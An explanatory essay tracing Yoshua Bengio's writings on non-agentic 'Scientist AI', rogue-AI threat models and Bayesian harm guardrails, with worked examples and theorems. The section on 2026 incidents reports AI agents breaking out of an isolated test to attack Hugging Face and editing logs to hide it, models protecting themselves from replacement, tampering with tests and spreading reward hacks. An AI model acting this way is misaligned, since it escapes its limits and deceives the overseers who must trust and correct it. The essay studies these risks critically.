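# Yoshua Bengio's 2023–2024 essays and the origins of LawZero's Scientist AI

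## The May 2023 proposal for an AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies nearly all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Since 2023 he has worked mainly on the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio traced his writing on the idea to a blog post of May 2023.

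Bengio had taken an interest in catastrophic AI risk for about a decade, but he told himself that the danger was remote and that others would fix it in time. He later called this motivated reasoning in an open letter on his blog, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He stopped thinking this way after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the chatbot was well ahead of what he had thought the field could do. In another post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years but changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years after ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4.

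### Goals, theories and probabilities

In this literature, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions to reach goals. Alignment is the problem of getting an agent's goals and behaviour to match what people want. Much of the difficulty comes from subgoals, the intermediate goals an agent forms while pursuing the one its users set. In May 2023, Bengio gave the example of an agent whose goal is to cure cancer. It might choose to disrupt a molecular pathway that tumours use to evade the immune system. If human reproduction depends on the same pathway, the cure endangers the species, even though the agent has pursued the goal its users gave it.

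Bengio's alternative starts from the way an ideal scientist handles doubt. A theory, in this sense, is a candidate explanation of the data that also yields predictions. Suppose someone comes home to a wet kitchen floor. Either the dog knocked over its water bowl or a pipe is leaking, and from past experience they put 75% on the dog and 25% on the pipe. Then they find the bowl empty. The chance of an empty bowl is perhaps 90% after a spill. If a pipe is leaking, the bowl would be empty only if the dog had drunk it dry, which has a chance of, say, 30%. Multiplying each theory's initial probability by the chance of an empty bowl under that theory gives 0.675 for the dog and 0.075 for the pipe. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 90% and 10%. They are the posteriors, the probabilities of each theory after taking the data into account.

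The chance that the floor will be wet again tomorrow is perhaps 20% if the dog was the cause and 90% if the pipe was. The posterior predictive is the average of these chances, each weighted by the posterior of its theory: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%. Someone who adopted only the more likely theory would have answered 20%, ignoring the pipe. Statisticians call the whole procedure Bayesian inference.

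### The essay as Bengio first published it

On 7 May 2023 Bengio posted *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?* A reader reposted the full text the next day, preserving wording that Bengio has since replaced on his own site. He proposed AI systems that would only model the available observations and answer people's questions about them, with probabilities attached. Humans would choose the questions and take all the actions. A user could ask which experiment to run next, but a person would decide whether to run it. Bengio acknowledged that such a system could not wash dishes, but he expected it to help find therapies, materials that capture carbon dioxide, and better ways of teaching.

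Bengio thought this design avoided the alignment problem altogether. An agent is dangerous because it pursues its goal through subgoals that nobody can foresee. Bayesian inference needs no goal of that kind. Training scores a network on how well its probabilities fit the data, not on whether it pleases the user or gets something done in the world. Bengio specified that even seeking knowledge would not be an explicit goal. Without a goal, the system has no subgoals to go wrong, and because it takes no actions, its mistakes do harm only when a person acts on them.

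The proposal makes two safety claims, that the AI cannot act and that it has no drive to, and early readers asked which one Bengio was relying on. An AI that is safe only because nobody has connected it to anything stops being safe when somebody does. If it is safe because its training gave it no aims, it could remain so for longer, but someone has to show that training on prediction alone does not produce aims. Bengio assumed this in the essay.

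### Why larger networks should approach the exact answers

Bayesian inference can require a great deal of computation. A person can compare two theories about a kitchen floor by hand, but the number of possible theories about cell biology grows exponentially with the number of parts. Bengio's solution is amortized inference, in which researchers train a neural network to approximate the probabilities. Most of the computation happens during training, so each later question takes little. In the essay he wrote that larger networks, trained for longer, are guaranteed to converge on the Bayesian answers.

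He explained the reasoning in a talk seven months later, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023). His group works on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build and propose theories one at a time. In simplified form, training pushes the network towards this equation:

q(theory) × Z = P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The vertical bar means "given". The right side contains the probability of the theory before the data and the probability that the theory assigns to the data, and a computer can work out both for any single theory. On the left, q is the probability with which the network proposes that theory, and Z is a number the network learns during training. The training error is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If the error falls to zero for every theory, Z equals the sum of the right-hand sides over all theories, because the q's add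 up to one. Dividing each right-hand side by Z then gives the exact posterior. In the kitchen example, the right-hand sides are 0.675 and 0.075, so Z is 0.75 and the values of q are 90% and 10%.

So the network gives the exact posterior when its training error is zero, and a bigger network with more training can get closer to that point. More computing power should therefore make this approach safer. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, Bengio expected more computing power to make a system better at finding loopholes in its reward, and so more dangerous.

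However, the guarantee applies only in the limit and requires the equation to hold for every theory. If the network never proposes a particular good theory, it gets no signal that it has missed one, and Bengio himself said that nothing ensures it will find them all. The demonstrations were also small. One of the four papers he cited in the essay dealt with classifying small tables of data, and in the talk he described his group's work on cause-and-effect graphs as fairly small-scale compared with a full model of the world. A questioner from MIT doubted that amortized inference would cope with types of problem absent from its training. Bengio answered, correctly, that neural networks generalise to new cases every day, but this does not guarantee that they always will.

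Even the exact Bayesian answer can mislead if the list of theories omits the true one. If a neighbour's washing machine flooded the kitchen, 27% is a correctly calculated average over two wrong explanations. Bengio called the path forward fairly clear in the May essay, but in the FAQ he described building the same kind of tool as an open research problem that nobody yet knew how to solve reliably, which seems the fairer description.

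### The version now on his site

The current text under the same title is substantially different. *AI Scientists* now divides the system into two networks. The first, the "AI Scientist", only generates theories, with probabilities close to P(theory | data). The second learns only from the AI Scientist and answers questions, estimating P(answer | question, data). Bengio calls it the "AI Agent" because a user can ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answer, or can give it a goal and sensor readings and let it pick the next action. In the kitchen example, the AI Scientist would propose the dog nine times out of ten and the pipe once, while the AI Agent would produce the 27% estimate.

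Bengio considers the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI. He compares it to a theoretical physicist who reads everything but never does an experiment, and imagines its output as something like scientific papers, in language people can follow.

The later version drops the section on humans and AI scientists working together, including its list of benefits. In a new section, "Quantitative Safety Guarantees", Bengio objects that developers of advanced AI rely on spot checks. They try a finite number of questions and look for harmful answers, but they cannot quantify the remaining risk as the builders of a bridge or a nuclear plant can. Bengio wants to estimate, before each action, the probability that it causes major harm, averaged over the theories that fit the data. If the estimate exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by humans, the system rejects the action. He worked on the mathematics of such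 a rule in his 2024 essays. The main change to the 2023 proposal is that the machinery has a second use, absent from the first version, as a check on AI systems that do act.

Some smaller edits go in the same direction. The cancer example no longer ends with the threat to human reproduction. Bengio now expects agents to form the subgoal of avoiding shutdown and to use deception to achieve it. He also adds misuse, such as instructions for making bioweapons, to the problems he says an AI limited to proposing theories would avoid entirely. This is hard to accept, because a good new theory of how a pathogen spreads would help anyone who wants to spread one.

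A copy of Bengio's *AI Scientists* dated 21 May 2025 already has the new text. The largest change concerns question answering, one of the two uses that Bengio declared safe in May 2023. The new text calls the network that answers questions an "Agent". Critics had been attacking the essay on this very point.

### Do tools turn into agents?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, summarises the history of both the proposal and the objection. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2011. His model was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but the tool displays the result and the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose which of these their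 software does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined "oracle AI", a system confined to answering questions. He worried that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or act to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Even one that worked perfectly would give its owner immense power. In his December 2023 talk, Bengio insisted that his "pure scientist" was not an oracle, since it only explains data, although by that definition the system in the first version of his essay was an oracle.

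Programmers can undo Karnofsky's separation by putting back the step that executes the action. A public example from the spring of 2023 was Auto-GPT, a free program that topped the charts on the code-sharing site GitHub. *On AutoGPT* describes it as turning GPT-4 into a prototype of a self-directed agent. The program repeatedly prompts the language model for the next step towards a goal, carries out that step and reports the result back to the model, which only answers the prompts.

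Readers immediately objected that a wrapper could turn Bengio's proposed AI into an agent, and he did not dispute it. In the FAQ, he wrote that he was quite confident people could build safe and useful oracles, but that it would not be difficult to turn one into an autonomous AI this way. A recipe for safe AI was therefore not enough without political conditions that make people follow it. The older post *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool could become an agent even without a careless programmer. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses all of their resources, those resources include the AI itself, which is possibly the most capable of them, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge.

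The rewritten essay partly addresses this problem, because a network that outputs only theories, and never a next action, is hard to turn into an agent with a short script like Auto-GPT's. But Bengio also describes how to add the missing part by training another network on the AI Scientist's output. Needing a training run instead of a script is unlikely to stop a company or state that has the AI Scientist.

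Gwern gives two reasons to think people would want to turn such an AI into an agent, one economic and one about intelligence. The economic reason is that people are slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. In chess between teams of humans and computers, the humans at first added a great deal, but by around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Bengio largely agrees. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, also from May 2023, he expected armies and competing companies to find that more autonomy gives them stronger systems. Gwern also cites a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agency.

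Gwern makes the bolder claim that agents will also be better than tools at understanding things. An agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so it should do at least as well if it has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. It can also gather the data it needs. The Go program AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

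This argument weakens Bengio's proposal less than the economic one does. Much of Gwern's evidence is about choices inside the computer, such as which part of an input to process, how long to compute, or which examples to train on. Bengio's design can use all of those, and his GFlowNets already borrow exploration methods from reinforcement learning to search among theories. The design can't run experiments in the world at its own pace, but it could still recommend them, as the first version of the essay allowed, and people would carry them out more slowly. That delay is tolerable in theoretical physics but not in trading or war. Gwern also remarks that GPT-3 was good at imitating agents although it had learned only to predict text. This is a bigger problem for Bengio because it is some evidence against the assumption that training on prediction produces no goal-directed behaviour.

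In May 2023 Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous AI unless its makers proved it safe, and he welcomed the bills to regulate AI then before legislators in Canada and the European Union. He cited the agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as precedents. A reader pointed out that cloning is a weak precedent because it repels people and has less economic value than advanced AI. Another critic argued that Bengio had removed the alignment problem only by definition and left a harder one, the ethics of the people who would use the AI. A more sympathetic reader thought the ban could be temporary, because researchers could use tool AI to solve alignment and then build agents. A temporary ban would require much less of governments, but this plan assumes that alignment has a solution and that researchers can find it with tool AI.

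Bengio himself wondered in the essay whether the current world order was suited to the necessary coordination. By December 2023 he was calling the non-agentic scientist a "simple but incomplete solution", because defending against hostile AI would probably require an agent. Regulation was supposed to keep people from turning tools into agents, but in October 2026 he wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation was on course to arrive in time. He has changed the design instead. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, he described a non-agentic predictor and an agent that LawZero would build on top of it, with guarantees from the same kind of mathematics.

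## The May 2023 argument that autonomous AI could turn on humanity

An AI that never acts is much less useful, so building one makes sense only if AI that does act is dangerous. Bengio argued that acting AI is dangerous in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, posted later in May 2023. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways that would be catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity, possibly endangering the species or the biosphere.

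### Two hypotheses and three claims

Bengio starts from the hypothesis that brains are biological machines, so people who worked out the principles of human intelligence could build a computer with the same abilities. Anyone who rejects this has to believe either that intelligence needs a supernatural ingredient or that no other hardware can reproduce what brain tissue does. He also hypothesizes that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learn, and read the whole internet. Bengio concedes that brains evolved some learning tricks that AI still lacks. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips draws about a million watts.

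From these hypotheses he derives three claims:

1. Someone could build a superintelligent AI, smarter than people across the board, that sets and pursues its own goals.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know the principles of superintelligence.

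Bengio supports the first claim by pointing out that reinforcement learning already produces systems that pursue goals, so only the superintelligence is missing. The second claim follows almost directly from his definitions. He imagines that people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to kill most of them, because humans are the main obstacle and nobody told it clearly enough what counts as harm. The third claim adds only that alignment can fail, which is hard to dispute because two decades of research have not produced a reliable method.

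All three claims are about what could happen, and Bengio says he has not shown that anyone will build such an AI or that it would do harm. This makes the conclusion easy to accept but not very informative, because how much to worry depends on how likely these outcomes are.

In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio suggested a way for experts to estimate them, assuming no major change in regulation. P(A) is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If they do, P(B) is the probability that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and P(C) that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the probability that existing defences then prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk is approximately:

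P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. With made-up values of 50%, 20%, 50% and 80%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%.

Bengio adds that reducing the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand would cut the risk by almost as much. This is right if dangerous users are very rare. Suppose a million people have access and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a catastrophic instruction. The chance that at least one of them does so is 63%, but it falls to 0.1% if only a thousand people have access. If the chance per person is one in ten thousand, however, the same restriction only lowers the risk from near certainty to about 10%.

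In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio cited a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. He used it to answer critics who compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite stake justifies acting on even a tiny probability. A 5% chance is not tiny. Bengio accepted, however, that such polls measure informed intuition and cannot be the only basis for policy.

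### Four ways it could happen

The quickest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one on purpose. Some people already want to kill on a large scale, out of hatred, a sense of injustice or psychosis, but they are rare and seldom have the means. Bengio fears that a public recipe for superintelligent AI would supply them. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region. Software is easy to copy, and an AI can take orders in ordinary language. He doubts that built-in restrictions would help much, because users found ways around ChatGPT's within months. Making AI more obedient to its owner would not help at all if the owner wants to do harm.

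People could also build such an AI by accident if it adopts harmful subgoals while pursuing the goal it was given. In Bengio's example, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might conclude that it needs more experience and data, and come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. In July 2024 he described the problem more generally. Developers give an AI a main goal, G, and safety instructions, S, which are only approximate because nobody can write down everything that is unacceptable. If G is easy to achieve within S, all goes well. If it is hard, the AI looks for ways to satisfy the letter of S but not its spirit, as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. Legislators can amend a law each time someone finds a loophole, but people may not get many chances to correct a superintelligent AI.

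Wireheading is a special case. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever that delivers pleasure through a wire in its brain, and keeps pressing until it dies of hunger. An AI that learns by reward might seize control of the reward. Its main goal could then become keeping the reward coming, which would give it a reason to stop people from interfering.

Bengio compares this to corporations. Society wants them to provide useful things without doing harm, but it can only instruct them to maximise profit within the law. A corporation may lobby for laws that let it earn more without providing more, which changes the rules that define its own success. Another may pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than the profit. The analogy explains well why a gap between a purpose and its measure matters more as power grows. It is weaker evidence about the final step, in which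 survival overrides everything else, because a corporation depends on employees who can refuse, while Bengio is worried about AI that would not need employees.

The last route is competition, which could produce a rogue AI without any single bad decision. Thousands of engineers and hackers keep changing the code and instructions of AI systems, and companies and armies copy the versions that perform best. Bengio expects more autonomous versions to win, since they can act to gather information and increase their own power. Over many rounds, this could lead to an AI whose dominant goal is to survive. Unlike natural selection, though, this process depends on people's choices, and people could select for safety if laws or customers made it worthwhile.

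Many of Bengio's remedies are therefore political. His ban on powerful autonomous AI would cover systems more capable than GPT-4 and would need both national laws and a treaty. Rival states might sign because a rogue AI would threaten all of them, much as fear of nuclear war brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate. He also wanted less inequality, better education and mental health care everywhere, and an end to war, so that fewer people would be likely to build a rogue AI deliberately. These changes would take generations, longer than Bengio thought people had. He rejected a global dictatorship that watches every citizen, because such a government would put its own power before preventing a catastrophe. He gave his technical remedy only one sentence, which repeated that the safest AI he could imagine had "no agency at all".

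### Would good AIs defeat the bad ones?

Many sceptics accept that someone may build a rogue AI but expect defenders to have powerful AI too. They argue that most people are not genocidal, so if everyone had such a system, the good systems would outnumber the bad. They therefore think restricting access is a mistake because it mainly weakens the defenders.

In the FAQ, Bengio agreed that AI could help with defence, for example by detecting new pathogens or protecting computer networks. But he argued that defenders would need AI that was itself safe, and nobody yet knew how to build that at a superhuman level. He wanted to restrict only systems that their developers could not show to be safe. He was most worried about a sudden jump, in which one group finds a better algorithm and its AI becomes far more capable than all others. Weaker AIs might then offer no protection even if they were in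 the majority, and the group would be holding "something like dynamite".

Bengio preferred to have neutral international organisations develop the most powerful AI, including a safe superhuman system to protect against rogue ones. He admitted that keeping the methods secret would slow this work. But a group breaking the treaty would also have to work in secret, probably with less money and fewer leading scientists.

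In July 2024 he added two replies. The first was that an AI may still behave badly when its owner means well, because of the problem with subgoals. The second was that the larger side may still lose if attacking is easier than defending. An attacker can develop a bioweapon quietly and release it all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure. Human armies have mostly avoided such weapons because a pathogen can infect the side that released it, but an AI would not catch the disease.

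The bioweapon example is strong because a single successful attack could be enough. It does not show that defenders would lose in general, and Bengio claimed only that nobody can be sure they would win. Defenders may do better in software, since a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. The objection does establish that defenders may need an agent, as Bengio had conceded by December 2023.

### The incidents of 2026

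In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI cybersecurity test began coordinating and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that the agents then tried to edit their activity logs to hide the cheating.

On 11 September 2026, Bengio discussed the causes of this and other recent incidents in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. Then they use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers, for completing tasks with tools, and for behaviour that human raters approve of. Afterwards the model behaves as if the rewards were still coming. Bengio concludes that the best way to predict a more capable agent's behaviour is to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do.

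Of the four routes from 2023, harmful subgoals fit the incidents best. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for almost any goal, so Bengio thinks they may explain why some AI systems act to protect themselves when they learn that a new version will replace them. Competition also plays a part, but as a race between companies rather than slow selection among random variations. In a speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September, he said that the developers admit the catastrophic risks but call themselves locked in a race. His account describes agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified, and does not include deliberate destruction.

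Wireheading, in which an AI short-circuits its own reward, is a harder case. The agents' cheating is what researchers call reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the developers did not intend. But an AI can cheat on a test without caring about reward itself. A contributor quoted in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that OpenAI's model o3 would wirehead if it could. The contributor thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding settings, even by tampering with the tests, and that a stronger version of this tendency could be dangerous for similar reasons.

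Bengio's 2026 account also includes causes that the May 2023 essay lacked, one of which is imitation. People wrote the training text while pursuing their own goals, and self-preservation is a common theme in it, so a model may pick up goals before anyone rewards it for anything. Josh Marshall summarised the essay in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* and stressed that developers do not know which values their models have absorbed. This is also a problem for Bengio's own alternative if it learns from human writing. LawZero's 2026 paper addresses this problem, which it calls implicit agency.

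Another cause is training on human approval, which can reward flattery over truth. Bengio warned in the June 2023 FAQ that this might teach models to deceive their raters. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect training to favour a model that breaks a rule whenever nobody would notice over one that always follows it. The rule-breaking model collects rewards that the obedient one gives up. A general preference for simple solutions might counteract this, since always obeying is simpler.

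The last new cause is collaboration. In 2023 Bengio expected autonomous AI systems to compete with one another, but in these incidents they worked together. He now argues that cooperation is rational for agents whose goals overlap. In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a single accepted cheat spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when working alone, which suggests imitation as a simpler mechanism alongside overlapping goals. The agents often wrote that they copied the cheat because it had been accepted, although written reasoning can leave out the real cause. Developers who test agents only one at a time would miss this spread.

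The incidents are good evidence that ordinary training can produce harmful behaviour nobody asked for. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though their makers had multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent it. Another expert in the same article objected that the phrase "going rogue" obscures human decisions, because people asked an AI to hack and it did. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not explain why the agents attacked a target outside the test.

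The incidents do not confirm the larger claims of 2023. These agents were not superintelligent, they caused no catastrophe, and cheating on a test is far from making survival the dominant goal. Bengio also presents his explanations for self-preservation as hypotheses. If it comes mainly from imitating people, developers might reduce it by changing the training text, but if it comes from pursuing goals in general, it would reappear in any sufficiently capable agent.

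### What a solution would need

In July 2024 Bengio distinguished the technical problem of making AI behave as intended from the political problem of coordination. He wrote that if everyone coordinated perfectly, the technical problem would not strictly need solving, because people could refrain from risky experiments. Since coordination is imperfect, he thinks both problems need solving.

An AI without goals of its own would solve the technical problem. But a person who wants to destroy humanity would not choose it, and a company might not either if it expected an agent to earn more. A safe and competitive design could make restraint easier and help with defence if it came soon enough. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, notes that critics expect Scientist AI to arrive too late to matter. Even if it arrived in time, governments would still have to stop others from building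 dangerous AI.

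## The 2024 proposal to block actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

If defence against hostile AI needs an agent, people also need a way to stop that agent from doing harm. In his December 2023 talk, Bengio suggested checking each action before the agent takes it. He gave the example of a robot facing two doors, with two equally likely theories that fit everything it has seen. Under the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that settles on one theory has a one-half chance of settling on the second and going left. There is also a one-half chance that the first theory is true, so people die in a quarter of cases. A robot that takes both theories into account goes right, and nobody dies.

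### Why a single theory can be confidently wrong

Standard training tends to produce a model that settles on one theory. It adjusts a single network until the network fits the data or earns a high reward, and ignores other networks that would do equally well. In his February 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argued that even unlimited data may not solve this. Suppose that people who drink a lot of coffee sleep badly. Either coffee spoils their sleep or bad sleepers drink coffee to stay awake, and no number of such records can show which. The two theories make different predictions only about interventions, such as taking the coffee away. An agent's actions are also interventions, so a model that has picked the wrong theory can be confidently wrong about their effects.

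Bengio again weighs many theories at once. He treats them as computer programs of any length, so that they include every explanation people could think of. Before the AI sees any data, a theory that takes L bits to write down gets a probability proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its probability. The data then rule out nearly all the theories. Bengio calls a theory plausible if its posterior probability is high, and he assumes that the correct theory is among the plausible ones as long as the data are not consistently wrong.

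With a full list of plausible theories, an AI could act safely by refusing any action that at least one of them expects to cause major harm. Bengio's formula rejects an action a in a context c if some theory H satisfies

P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold

where D is the data. The left side is the probability that H is correct and the action does harm. To calculate it, one multiplies H's posterior by the chance of harm if H is true.

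In the talk, and in the rewritten version of his 2023 essay, Bengio compared the threshold with the average risk over all theories. He noticed that the correct theory might be the only one that predicts a catastrophe, and the other theories would then pull the average down. The new formula evaluates theories one at a time, but it does not fully implement the principle. A theory with a posterior of 2% can never score above 2%, even if it predicts disaster with certainty. The threshold therefore has to be lower than the posterior of the least likely theory that people want the AI to heed.

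### Missing modes

No computer can check every possible program, so Bengio again relies on amortized inference. A trained network would propose theories under which the action is harmful, much as a person about to act might think of a frightening possibility. If a thorough search found none above the threshold, the action would go ahead.

"Convergent" in the essay's title means that the estimated limit on the risk should approach the exact one as computing power grows. In an August 2024 post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio stressed that this requires increasing amounts of computation but not of data. An AI could also use extra computation on a difficult case, as AlphaGo does when it searches further ahead before a move.

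In practice, some of the network's probabilities will be slightly off, but developers can estimate by how much from the training error and add a safety margin. The network may also accept wrong theories. Bengio worries little about these, because they only make the AI too cautious and a check against the data can expose them. He slightly underestimates this risk, because probabilities add up to one, so many wrong theories together could take enough probability from the correct one to push it below the threshold.

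Bengio most fears a missing mode, a theory that deserves high probability but that the network overlooks. If only that theory predicts that an action will cause disaster, the AI will be confident that the action is safe. Training gives the network no feedback on theories it never proposes, so Bengio's group also trains it on theories from a more exploratory version, which proposes unlikely ones more often. The network may then generalise from the theories it has found. In Bengio's illustration, a network that has found good theories at three corners of a rectangle can guess that there is another at the fourth.

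Bengio's other remedy is to make the theories readable. Training would favour theories that the AI can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. Developers could then also feed in the whole scientific literature and have the AI test each published theory against the data. The prior would favour published theories because the AI can cite one instead of spelling it out, and pointing to one document among a billion takes only 30 bits. The AI might still miss theories, but only ones that people have missed too. In the talk, Bengio described the resulting guarantee as "not worse than any human", meaning that the action could still be outrageously dangerous, but nobody would have found it so.

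This would help most with familiar dangers and least with a superhuman agent that acts in ways no human theory covers. Bengio partly addresses this problem by having the same network propose actions and check them, so a theory missing from the check is also missing from the planning. The AI could still cause harm by accident, but it could not plan around its guardrail using a theory that the guardrail lacks. This protection disappears if the guardrail checks an agent that somebody else has trained.

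### Dalrymple and the British programme

The essay also mentions a stricter approach from Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple, in which a network would produce a mathematical proof that no plausible theory puts the risk above the threshold. In May 2024 Dalrymple, Bengio and others published a general framework called "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against both. In Bengio's version, the world model is the whole set of theories with their probabilities.

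Dalrymple was then directing Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's research funding agency, ARIA. ARIA (2024) described the programme's goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. This is a much narrower task than judging any action in any context. On 7 August 2024, ARIA announced Bengio's appointment as the programme's Scientific Director and said that his research aligned closely with the programme (*Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, 2024). Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes the core mission as building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI.

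### Two theorems

The same month, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out what a guardrail could guarantee with exact posteriors. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that person is in the minority, but the highest risk estimate is always at least as high as the true risk. Real theories are not equally credible, so the problem is to decide which ones the guardrail can safely exclude.

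Both of their main results assume that the true theory, H*, is on the AI's list and has a prior probability above zero. Proposition 3.3 also assumes that each observation comes independently from the same unchanging source, like repeated rolls of one die. The guardrail picks the theory H′ with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. Once there is enough data,

P(harm | a, c, H*, D) ≤ P(harm | a, c, H′, D)

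so the true risk is no higher than the risk according to H′. The proof is short. With enough data, H* has the highest posterior of all. If H′ is a different theory, it has a lower posterior but at least as high a product, so its harm probability must be higher. The proposition does not say how much data is enough.

An agent's observations depend on what it does, which breaks the assumption about the data. Proposition 4.5 does without it. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. People also choose δ, the chance they accept that the guarantee fails. If α < δ × P(H*), where P(H*) is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

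P(harm | a, c, H*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, c, H, D) among the theories kept

for all actions at all times. This works because the true theory seldom loses much probability. Misleading data can lower its posterior, but the chance that it ever falls below a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%. The mathematics is the same as for a gambler in a fair game, who has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by ten. A small enough α therefore keeps the true theory in the set.

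### A worked example

Suppose the AI has three theories about an action, and people want to block anything with a risk above 0.05.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0180 |

The products add up to 0.0197, which is the average risk, so a guardrail based on averaging allows the action. The essay's formula uses only the largest product, 0.018, and also allows the action. With the same threshold, the formula can never be stricter than averaging, because the largest product is one term of the sum. Proposition 3.3 selects C, which has the largest product, but then uses C's own harm probability of 0.90 and blocks the action.

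Under Proposition 4.5, the result depends on α. With α = 0.05, C drops out of the set because its posterior is below 0.05. The highest harm probability left is B's 0.01, so the action goes ahead. With α = 0.01, C stays and the guardrail blocks the action. If the true theory had a prior probability of 0.15 and people accept δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.015, so only the 0.01 setting meets it.

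The paper also has a weaker theorem that turns the essay's formula into a guarantee by dividing the largest product by δ × P(H*). Here that gives an upper limit of 0.018 / 0.015 = 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Lowering the essay's threshold from 0.05 to 0.00075 would have the same effect as the division, but then theory A alone would block the action, although it puts the chance of harm at one in a thousand.

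The main difficulty is that nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, and 0.15 is very optimistic. The essay's own prior would give a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down a probability of roughly 10^−30, so a 90% guarantee would require α to be below about 10^−31. The guardrail would then have to take into account theories that nobody would call plausible, and for almost any action at least one of them would probably predict disaster.

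### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine, or bandit, that offers ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden pattern determines which features bring a reward, and every payout includes random noise. There are 1,024 possible patterns, few enough for a computer to calculate the posteriors exactly. If a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. High payouts are therefore both the agent's goal and a danger to it, which the researchers meant to imitate the conflict between profit and safety.

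They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with four kinds of guardrail: one based on each of the two propositions, one that averaged over the theories, and a "cheating" one that used the true pattern. Even the cheating guardrail let the agent die often when it allowed a risk of up to 10% per step. Limiting the risk of each action does not keep the total risk low if an agent acts many times. For example, taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

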